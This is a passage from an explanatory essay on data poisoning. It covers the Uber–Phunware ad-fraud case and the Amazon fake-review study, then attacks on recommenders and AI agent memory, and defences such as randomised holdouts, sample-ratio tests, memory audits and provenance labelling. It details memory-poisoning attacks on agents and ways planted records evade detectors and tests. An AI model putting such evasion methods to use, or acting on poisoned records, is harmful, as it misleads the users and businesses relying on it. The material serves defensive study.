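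Phunware sued Uber over unpaid invoices in September 2017, and Uber responded with claims of its own, which it expanded in July 2019. According to AdExchanger's *Inside Uber's Fraud Suit Against Phunware*, Uber claimed that a scheme lasting several years had cost it $17 million, and that two Phunware employees had investigated and found that click flooding produced most of the installs credited to Phunware. Uber also alleged that other traffic came from web pages that sent visitors straight to an app store without a click, and that Phunware hid where the adverts ran by writing scripts that filled in the name of an app chosen at random from a prepared list.

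Phunware's *Settlement Agreement and Mutual General Release* (2020) records that on 12 August 2020 the court granted Uber's motion for sanctions and struck out both Phunware's complaint and its answer to Uber's claims. Two months later the parties settled for $6 million, and all denied wrongdoing. Phunware's *Form 8-K* (2021), a filing with the US securities regulator, reports that it made the final payment in September 2021 and that the court case ended the following month.

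Uber's law firm, Reed Smith, says the court sanctioned Phunware for destroying evidence, including logs of exactly where the adverts had run, and describes the result as a default judgment. The settlement agreement mentions only the struck pleadings. On either account, the court was penalising Phunware's conduct in the lawsuit and had not held a trial on whether the installs were fraudulent. If Reed Smith is right about the logs, some of the best evidence on that question no longer exists.

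Taptica, one of the five networks in the 2019 lawsuit, also settled. Its parent company, Tremor International, announced the terms in *Uber lawsuit settlement* (2020). Tremor paid $1.7 million, admitted nothing and noted that no court had found any wrongdoing. The two settlements brought Uber $7.7 million. That total is a poor guide to how many installs were falsely credited, because companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial, as Tremor said it did.

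### The market for fake reviews

Researchers who study fake reviews usually have to infer which ones are fake. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2020), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, instead observed the sellers who bought them. Amazon sellers used private Facebook groups to find people who would buy a product and leave a positive review in exchange for compensation. Research assistants joined the groups and recorded which products the sellers promoted there and for how long. Over nine months they found about 1,500 products, and the researchers followed each one's ratings, reviews, price and sales rank on Amazon.

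Many of the products already had high ratings and plenty of reviews. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews* (2021), the researchers' summary of their work, reports that after a seller began recruiting, the average rating of newly posted reviews rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and the number posted each week nearly doubled. Sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20, a figure the researchers partly estimated from sales ranks.

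If genuine reviews still averaged 4.3 stars and every planted one gave five, about 29% of that week's reviews must have been planted to produce an average of 4.5. This is slightly more than the quarter of an arm that the fraudsters needed in the refund log.

The planted reviews seem to have influenced Amazon's search ranking algorithm as well as shoppers. The products moved up substantially in search results and stayed there for several weeks, even though their ratings increase began to fade after two weeks. He et al. think the algorithm probably takes ratings and the number of reviews into account.

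None of this proves that the reviews caused the extra sales. Many sellers cut their prices and bought more advertising at the same time, and some may have started recruiting just when they expected demand to change. To separate these causes, the researchers used a temporary policy change in mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted reviews at a much higher rate than usual. Sellers who recruited reviewers just before or during this purge took the same steps as those who recruited at other times, but got little or no lasting increase in reviews.

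The researchers used these unlucky sellers as the control group in a difference-in-differences comparison:

effect = (change in sales rank for the other sellers) − (change in sales rank for the unlucky sellers).

If price cuts and extra advertising had the same effect in both groups, comparing the groups cancels that effect out and leaves the effect of the reviews. He and colleagues estimate the reviews' effect at about 16% of sales rank. Rank is a stand-in for sales, but this result is much better evidence of causation than the rise in sales alone.

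The method requires that the two groups would have followed the same trend if neither had obtained fake reviews. The researchers report that the groups were similar beforehand and used marketing in similar ways, but past data can't fully establish what would have happened afterwards. The purge also took place in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. The analysis removes shocks that affected all products equally in a given week, but it wouldn't remove one that fell mainly on the kinds of products whose sellers were recruiting at the time.

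### What happened when sellers stopped buying

Economists had suggested that fake reviews might be fairly harmless. If sellers of good products buy them more often than sellers of bad ones, the reviews work like advertising and help new products that don't have reviews yet. In that case, ratings should stay high after the seller stops buying reviews.

Instead, over eight weeks the average rating of new reviews fell from 4.4 stars to 4.1, the share of one-star reviews rose considerably, particularly for young products, and sales declined. Part of the drop in ratings was automatic, because planted five-star reviews had stopped arriving. But 4.1 is below the 4.3 stars that products averaged before recruiting began, which suggests that many of the new customers were disappointed. He and colleagues conclude that sellers use fake reviews mainly for low-quality products and that the reviews harm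 consumers.

Planted praise for a product attracts real buyers, whose reviews eventually provide evidence against it. Planted complaints about a good action discourage an agent from trying it, which cuts off the evidence that would show the complaints were false, as in the bandit attack by Jun and colleagues. An agent misled by planted praise should therefore recover more easily than one misled by planted complaints about an alternative, if it receives honest outcomes from the action it chose. On Amazon, though, recovery took weeks, and people had bought the products in the meantime.

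### False associations between items

Recommender systems on shopping and video sites rely heavily on patterns of use. If many people who looked at item A also looked at item B, the system infers that someone interested in A would like B. In a co-visitation attack, an attacker creates a false link between two items by having fake users visit both.

How many fake visits this takes depends on how the system measures the connection. Suppose 400 people have visited both A and a related item B, which has had 2,000 visitors. The attacker wants an obscure item, T, to outrank B in the recommendations shown beside A. T has had 50 visitors, none of whom visited A. If the system ranks items by the number of shared visitors, the attacker needs 401 fake users. If it ranks them by the proportion of an item's visitors who also visited A, B scores 20% and the attacker needs only 13 fake users, because 13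 out of 63 is just over 20%. Ranking by proportion is a sensible way to stop popular items from dominating every list, but it makes obscure items easy to promote, just as a rarely tried arm was easy to falsify in the refund log.

Yang, Gong and Cai tested co-visitation attacks on real web services in 2017. An experiment on a live service is good evidence that the service accepted false visits at the time, because the attack had to get past any protections in place. It doesn't show how often anyone had done the same for profit, and services have had years to change their systems.

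Most later research uses simulations, in which researchers add fake users to a public data set, train a recommender on it and count how many real users would see the promoted item. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *IndirectAD* that earlier attacks typically needed more than 1% of all users to be fake, or more than 10,000 accounts on a service with a million users. Sceptics had therefore doubted that such attacks were practical. The paper's own attack uses 0.05% to 0.1% and works through an intermediate item, called the trigger.

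1. The attacker trains a substitute recommender on part of the data, which might come from a public release. The attacker doesn't need to know how the real system works.
2. Using the substitute, the attacker tests which item would be easiest to promote to the intended audience. This becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker creates fake users whose activity promotes the trigger, and has them interact with the target item too.
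4. The recommender learns that the two items go together, so the people to whom it recommends the trigger also become likelier to see the target.

The trigger helps because the target may be unrelated to the audience's interests. To promote the target directly, an attacker would have to overcome a lot of genuine evidence that the audience doesn't want it.

Mao and colleagues tested three recommenders on four data sets covering books, art supplies, video games and films. In one test on Amazon book data, the target item appeared in the top 20 recommendations of 1.14% of users when fake users equalled 0.1% of the total, and of 0.38% of users when they equalled 0.05%. The closest comparable attack achieved zero in both cases. Showing that many users an item nobody would otherwise have seen could be worth money on a large service, but it is far from controlling what people see.

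These rates also may not carry over to a large service. The film data set has only about 6,000 users, so 0.05% of them is three accounts. On a service with a million users, the same share would be 500 accounts, and the simulations can't establish whether 500 would have the same effect. The same doubt arose about votes used to retrain a language model.

Mao and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only what false records do once they are in the training data. They did not test whether the fake accounts would survive a real platform's registration limits and its bot and fraud detectors. Having every fake user interact with the same two items can itself look suspicious, so they also tried a version in which only some of them do, and it kept part of the effect.

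### From human victims to AI agents

In the Uber and Amazon cases, the false inferences came mostly from people or simple rules. Uber's staff relied on a last-click rule, and Amazon shoppers relied on star ratings. An AI agent would not necessarily do better with the same numbers. Suppose an automated bidding system divides an advertising budget among networks to minimize the cost per credited install. A network that floods the log with false clicks has almost no costs, so it can undercut every honest competitor on price. The system would move its budget to that network and, by its own measure, its performance would improve.

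An automated system could also make the mistake faster. Uber paid for its campaign for about two years before suspending it, and claimed that an internal team had monitored the networks throughout. A bidding system that updates daily could shift most of its budget within a week. But it could also pause a network in a few randomly chosen cities, at little cost, to measure the effect of its ads, which Uber learned only by accident.

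The effect sizes don't carry over to AI agents, because the 16% change in sales rank reflects how shoppers in 2020 responded to stars and reviews. A shopping agent might read hundreds of reviews and notice that the favourable ones all arrived in the same fortnight, or it might look only at the average rating and follow it more strictly than a person would. The MemForm results on fabricated records give some reason for concern.

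Field evidence on agents themselves is different. Tenet's test with fake error reports showed that outsiders can influence working agents through the records those agents read. But the agents had not inferred from a pattern of false outcomes that running the researchers' code would help.

Uber also had remedies that an agent lacks. It could question MoPub, demand internal documents through the courts and sue for its money. An agent that notices odd figures usually has only the log to examine, unless its operators give it a way to check the figures with someone outside.

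### The cases nobody found

The documented cases include only manipulation that somebody noticed. Uber began to look closely only after a dispute over where its adverts appeared, and the signs it then cited were crude, such as an app with more clicks than users. He and colleagues could study only sellers who recruited in groups that a research assistant could join, so their data would not include a seller who privately paid a few friends.

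This makes the record a biased sample. If there were 100 crude campaigns and 100 subtle ones, and investigators discovered half of the crude ones but only 2% of the subtle ones, the record would hold 50 crude campaigns and two subtle ones. Someone relying on the record alone would conclude that 96% of manipulation is crude, when the true figure is 50%. A detector trained on those 52 cases would learn mainly to recognise the crude kind.

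The bias makes it impossible to estimate from known cases how often planted correlations succeed. Discovered campaigns may have been unusually large, which would make the typical campaign look more damaging than it is. They may also have been unusually clumsy, in which case the most harmful campaigns could be missing from the record. Published experiments are also biased, because researchers have more reason to report an attack that works than one that fails.

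The Amazon study reduces the problem somewhat, because the researchers identified products through sellers' efforts to recruit reviewers, not through suspicious reviews. Their sample therefore includes products whose planted reviews Amazon's own checks might never have caught. The same approach could help with AI agents, since investigators who watch the markets for false ratings, clicks or accounts can learn of an attack even if nothing in the agent's log looks wrong.

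## Detecting planted data and checking effects by randomised trial

Uber found out how little its adverts were adding only because it happened to stop them. An agent can set up the same comparison on purpose by withholding the action in a random set of cases, called a holdout. Because the agent decides which cases get the action, attackers lose some of their influence over the record, but they can still lie about what happened afterwards.

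### What a private random draw can do

Suppose the refund agent privately tosses a coin for each request to decide whether to skip the identity check. Attackers file a share ε of all requests and can't tell whether the agent ran the check. Their requests then split between the arms like everyone else's, and the outcomes they report have the same average, q, in both. Write p₁ for the genuine share of good outcomes when the agent skips the check and p₀ for the share when it checks. The measured difference is

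[(1 − ε)p₁ + εq] − [(1 − ε)p₀ + εq] = (1 − ε)(p₁ − p₀).

The planted outcomes cancel out in the comparison between the trial's groups. If attackers file a quarter of the requests, the ten-point harm from skipping the check looks like 7.5 points, but apart from chance variation it still appears as a harm, not a benefit. The agent needs roughly one and a half to two times as many cases to detect the smaller gap.

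The random draw has to stay private. Many companies assign users by a fixed calculation, so that each person gets the same treatment on every visit. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes eBay's version, which scrambles a user's identifier (such as a cookie) together with a seed number and sorts the results into 100 buckets. Someone who learned the seed of such a system could work out in advance which identifiers lead to which arm. If the action is visible, an attacker may not need the seed, because they can delete the cookie and return for another draw. A shop could prevent that by basing the draw on the order number, which the customer can't replace.

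Hiding the action itself is harder, since customers notice a demand for identification. The average planted outcome can then differ between the arms. With q₁ for the skipped arm and q₀ for the checked arm, the measured difference becomes

(1 − ε)(p₁ − p₀) + ε(q₁ − q₀).

Fraudsters who complain only after a check have q₁ = 1 and q₀ = 0. Skipping the check then looks better once they file more than 9.1% of requests, as in the original log, so randomisation no longer prevents them from flipping the sign of the estimate.

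Sometimes the agent can use a less visible action, such as comparing a request with the account's past behaviour without asking the customer for anything. It can also measure an outcome that the attacker can't fake. For example, false clicks on a network's adverts don't change an app's total installs. Comparing total installs between cities randomly chosen to have the adverts or not would therefore expose the false clicks, unless the network could fake installs too.

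### What a holdout costs

A randomised trial has to withhold the better treatment from some cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point gap at the usual 5% significance level, the shop needs about 350 cases in each arm. The 350 unchecked cases would include about 35 bad outcomes that a check would have prevented. Detecting a two-point gap takes about 8,400 cases per arm and would allow about 168 preventable bad outcomes. The number of cases needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so measuring a subtle harm allows more bad outcomes in total than measuring an obvious one.

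A shop that worries about later attacks could keep a small holdout permanently. If it handles 100,000 requests a year and leaves 1% of them unchecked, it accepts about 100 extra bad outcomes a year and can estimate the difference in bad outcome rates between checked and unchecked requests to within about three percentage points.

The people who bear these harms usually haven't agreed to them. Medical researchers normally randomise patients only when experts are genuinely unsure which treatment is better, and they stop early if one is clearly worse. Planted records can undermine the first safeguard by creating false uncertainty. A shop that believed the falsified refund log would think it fair to run a trial of skipping the check. Half of the fraudsters' requests would then go through unchecked during the trial, so they would get part of what they wanted even if it eventually exposed them.

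The shop can limit the damage by compensating victims, setting a maximum loss at which the trial ends, and leaving out expensive purchases, though the trial then provides no evidence about those purchases. For some actions, a live trial of any size is indefensible. For example, an operations agent shouldn't install software from an unknown source on randomly chosen customer servers to test it, although it could test the software on an isolated copy of a server.

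### Counting the cases in each arm

A randomised trial also gives the defender something to check, because the intended split is known. A sample-ratio test compares the number of cases in each arm with that split. For an even split of n cases with n₁ in one arm, the test statistic is

z = (n₁ − n/2) / (√n / 2).

In about 5% of clean trials, z falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 by chance. *How to Measure Your App* (2020) recommends the check as a practical way to detect selection bias, and lists incorrect assignment and lost telemetry among the causes of a mismatch.

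The table applies the test to the refund log with 1,000 genuine cases in each arm. Each attack does just enough to make skipping the check look at least as good as checking.

| Attack | Good cases, skipped arm | Good cases, checked arm | Size of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 334 successes to the skipped arm | 934 of 1,334 (70.0%) | 700 of 1,000 (70.0%) | 6.9 |
| Add 167 complaints to the checked arm | 600 of 1,000 (60.0%) | 700 of 1,167 (60.0%) | 3.6 |
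| Delete 143 complaints from the skipped arm | 600 of 857 (70.0%) | 700 of 1,000 (70.0%) | 3.3 |
| Add 101 successes to the skipped arm and 101 complaints to the checked arm | 701 of 1,101 (63.7%) | 700 of 1,101 (63.6%) | 0 |
| Delete 101 complaints from the skipped arm and 101 successes from the checked arm | 600 of 899 (66.7%) | 599 of 899 (66.6%) | 0 |

The test detects the attacker who adds 334 successes, since chance would produce a mismatch that large about once in 200 billion trials. It also detects one-sided deletion, but it misses both balanced attacks. Adding 202 records in balance takes fewer records than adding 334 successes to one arm. It also needs little planning, because if the agent assigns fraudsters at random and they complain only after a check, their cases will split almost evenly between the arms.

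The stage at which the shop counts requests also matters. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) recommends repeating the test when the system allocates users to an arm, when their devices activate the assigned version, and when users reach the point where the versions differ. A refund agent could count requests when it assigns them, when it starts the check and when it logs an outcome. If the arms' counts match at first but differ at the end, customers may have given up during the check, or someone may have removed records.

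Large companies run this test constantly, so false alarms become a problem. Nie and colleagues compared several tests on data from 519 long-running eBay experiments. A t-test, the kind eBay first used, raised 719 false alarms in 14,517 readings without a mismatch, and only 28% of its alarms were correct. eBay replaced it with a sequential test, which allows for repeated looks at the data and tolerates small deviations. The sequential test raised 16 false alarms, and 95% of its alarms were correct. Both tests caught just under half of the mismatches, but the researchers had labelled any difference above 1% as a mismatch, even in samples so small that chance could explain it.

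The tolerance lets some planted data go undetected. With an even split, eBay's published formula can't raise an alarm until one arm holds more than 50.5% of the cases. In a trial with a million cases, an attacker could add about 10,000 successes to one arm without triggering an alarm. That would raise a 60% success rate in that arm by about 0.8 percentage points, which matters if the true effect is small.

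A 2021 eBay trial shows how an action can change the recorded data even when nobody attacks the trial. The company's filter treated visitors as bots if they did too much in too short a time. The site version being tested was slow in one country, so bots there took longer over each step and many passed the filter. User counts in the trial's arms differed by about 3% for assigned users, 5% for users who visited the site and 11% in the affected country, while many other countries showed no difference. Other experiments in the affected country also recorded more traffic.

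An agent could make the same mistake by removing suspicious accounts after it has acted. If the action affects how suspicious an account looks, the filter will remove different kinds of people from the two arms. It's safer to filter only on information recorded before the random draw.

### What no test can detect

A trusted baseline can expose attacks that keep the arms the same size. Suppose the shop knows from an earlier, clean period that 60% of unchecked cases end well, and compares 1,000 new cases with that figure. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or 1.55 percentage points, so a 5% test raises an alarm only when the new rate is more than about three points from 60%.

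Fraudsters can produce a three-point shift by writing 7.5% of the arm's records, all of them successes. Since chance can push the rate either way, the test would miss this attack about half the time. With 100,000 cases, the margin falls to 0.3 points and the planted share that can go undetected falls to about 0.75%, but the number of such records rises from about 75 to about 750.

A shop that repeats the 5% test every day on fresh, clean data should expect a false alarm about every 20 days. To reduce that to one in 1,000 days, it would have to widen its margin at 1,000 cases to about five points. The baseline also goes out of date as customers and products change, which can set off an alarm even when nobody has planted data.

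Without trusted data, a better test won't help, because a clean log and a falsified one can look identical. Suppose 75% of the recorded cases in the skipped arm are good, compared with 70% in the checked arm. That fits a clean log and a helpful action, but it also fits a harmful action that works 60% of the time, with planted good cases making up 37.5% of the arm's records. Any test will raise an alarm equally often in both situations, so one that catches the attack 90% of the time also rejects 90% of clean logs from a helpful action.

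Recording more about each case may break the tie. Let f(r) be the genuine frequency of a type of record r, and g(r) its frequency in the clean log that the attacker wants to imitate. An append attacker can copy that log exactly if

g(r) ≥ (1 − ε)f(r) for every type r,

and if the attacker can forge every type of record needed to make up the difference. In the example, complaints make up 40% of the genuine cases. The attacker can dilute them to 0.625 × 40% = 25%, which is exactly the share in the clean log. If each genuine success also carried a courier's confirmation that fraudsters couldn't forge, the planted successes would stand out. A detector therefore depends on finding some feature that attackers can't copy, or haven't thought to copy.

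### Detectors tested against realistic fakes

Recommender systems offer some evidence on how hard it is to detect planted data. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called DLDA. It trains a generative model on a quarter of a site's data, then uses the model to invent plausible users who also interact with the item the attacker wants to promote. The attack added one invented user for every 100 real ones.

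On a film-rating data set, the fake users looked more normal than the real ones. Their average distance from the centre of the real users' distribution was 1.13, compared with 1.63 for real users, so a filter that removes the most unusual accounts would tend to remove real users first. The fakes were also much more alike, with a variance in that distance of 0.03 against 0.35, so a defender might do better to look for groups of suspiciously similar accounts. But the data set has only 942 users, so fakes equal to 1% of users would number only about nine, and Qiao and colleagues report scores rather than detection or false-positive rates.

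Wang and Du (2025), in *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles*, added 50 generated users to a similar data set of 943 people. They then ran a detector that starts from a few known spammers and looks for accounts linked to them through the items they rated. For one target item, the detector found 18% to 20% of the fakes produced by the paper's new methods, and only 16% to 18% of the accounts it flagged were fake. One pair of figures corresponds to 8 fakes among 49 flagged accounts, which would mean the detector wrongly flagged 41 genuine users, a false-positive rate of about 4.3%.

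An outlier detector did worse than guessing on the same fakes. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random real user, was between 0.26 and 0.30, where guessing gives 0.5. In a separate test without personal details such as age, Wang and Du modelled the fakes on users who already liked the target item. This raised the share of users who saw the item in their top five from 13% to 21%, but the spammer-based detector then found 78% of the fakes instead of 29%. An attacker may therefore have to accept a weaker attack to stay hidden.

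Screening the text of each record can miss plain false statements because nothing in their wording distinguishes them from true ones. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added such statements, including a wrong number of playlists, to an assistant's memory. These statements made up 1.2% of the entries and cut the assistant's accuracy from 85% to 30%. A four-stage filter rejected none of the 360 false statements, although it caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences containing suspicious words.

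Even a detector that catches most attacks can be useless if attacks are rare. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, tested an alarm that goes off when an agent reads from memory and then sends a message. Across 13 models, 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless runs set it off. If 1% of runs are attacks, at most 3.85% of the alarms would be correct, with about 25 false alarms for each correct one. Even if a detector caught every attack and wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless runs, about half of its alarms would be false.

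### Searching memory after something goes wrong

An auditor who already knows that an agent has done harm can avoid much of the base-rate problem. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a harmful action and looks for the memory entries that caused it.

1. Collect the harmful events and the memory entries the agent read before each one.
2. Remove one entry at a time, replay the event and see whether the harm disappears.
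3. Look for entries that contradict others on similar subjects.
4. Combine the two scores, delete the highest-ranked entries and test the agent again.

The audit was tested on agents whose memories an attacker had poisoned through ordinary conversation. One agent gave wrong answers to questions containing the word "food", and another bought a particular brand when users wanted a toothbrush. With GPT-4o, the audit reduced the attack's success rate from 70% to zero on the questions and from 83.3% to zero on the shopping task. Deleting the same number of memory entries at random made little difference.

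The results depended on how much weight the auditor gave the replay score when combining the scores. Tan and colleagues used 0.6. The attack on GPT-4o still succeeded on 34% of the questions at a weight of 0.4 and on 29% at 0.8, and a defender facing a new attack wouldn't know which weight to choose. The paper doesn't give a false-positive rate, the share of genuine entries that the audit deletes.

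The audit also failed once false entries made up about a quarter of the memory. After the audit, attacks still succeeded 60% of the time on the questions, with 25% of entries false, and 86.7% of the time on the shopping task, with 24% false. With so many false entries, removing one leaves others that support the same behaviour, and they no longer look out of place. A planted correlation is likely to cause the same difficulty even when planted records are a much smaller share of the data, because it consists of many records that each have a small effect. For example, removing any one of the 202 planted refund cases would hardly change the estimate.

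Deleting the original entry may not be enough either, because an agent that has acted on it may have stored new copies, which an auditor also has to find. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on memory, tracks these copies separately from the entries the attacker planted.

### Which attacker each safeguard stops

Cryptographic signatures stop intruders from forging records, but they don't stop customers from lying, because the shop would sign an accurate record of a false complaint. The shop can also use a hash chain to reveal deletions. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the previous entry, so removing an entry breaks the sequence. Someone who controls the whole log could rebuild the chain, so the shop should keep copies of the latest code elsewhere.

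Labelling each record with its source helps against outsiders who disguise where information came from. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, notes that an agent can lose track of the source by summarising a web page in its own words. Louck's system labels information on arrival by the channel it came through, and anything derived from an untrusted source stays untrusted. Such information can't justify a payment or other consequential action unless two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that exact action. In tests on eight models, attacks that hid the source succeeded up to 68% of the time against other defences and never against this one.

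Louck's guarantee assumes that the trusted channels are secure, and it doesn't cover answers that are biased but trigger no consequential action. It is also hard to apply to agents that learn from the public. If every customer is an untrusted source, the average of 10,000 customer ratings is untrusted too, and the agent would need separate confirmation before acting on it.

A gentler approach is to give untrusted records less weight, but Karunanidhi found no setting that worked well. The memory system ranked entries by their similarity to the question and by trust in their source. At the default weights, accuracy under attack was 31.7%, hardly better than the 30% without source weighting. Increasing the weight on trust raised accuracy to 47.5%. But when there was no attack and the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the same increase cut accuracy from 85.8% to 4.2%.

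Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the retrieved text can come from untrusted sources, but has not tested this. The limit would have to be tight, because accuracy in the undefended test fell to 30% when false statements made up only a fifth of the entries the model read.

Zhang and colleagues propose two checks, neither of which they tested. The first is an alert when one source dominates a metric, for example when a single account supplies 90% of a tool's failures. This would catch an attacker with one account or one compromised client program. But an attacker with 101 accounts could evade it by planting one success from each, since no account would supply more than 0.1% of the arm. In Kim's experiments, limits on each source also gave little protection once the analyst refitted the models. The second check compares the events that client programs send with the events that arrive.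 It would reveal tampering in transit, but not false events sent by the client itself.

Independent measurement stops attackers who control only the usual reporting channel. Staff could investigate a random sample of refund cases instead of relying on complaints. After the balanced attack, a sample of 32 cases from the skipped arm has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 101 planted successes. This helps only if the staff can recognise a planted case and the attacker can't influence the staff too.

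A small trusted sample can also replace the public log for estimating large effects. It excludes attackers who can't pass verification, however many accounts they create. With 400 verified outcomes in each arm, the standard error of the difference is about 3.4 points, so a true ten-point gap would usually be clear. But the shop would need about 35,000 verified outcomes per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gap.

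Limiting the trial to trusted customers can bias its result. An identity check is useful mainly because some requests come from fraudsters using other people's names. If the shop tests the check only on requests from customers it can vouch for, it leaves out most of the fraud, and the check will seem to inconvenience customers for little benefit. A better trial would include every request but ask the real account holder about the outcome, using contact details that were on file before the request arrived. Fraudsters could still submit requests, but they would no longer be the ones reporting the outcomes.
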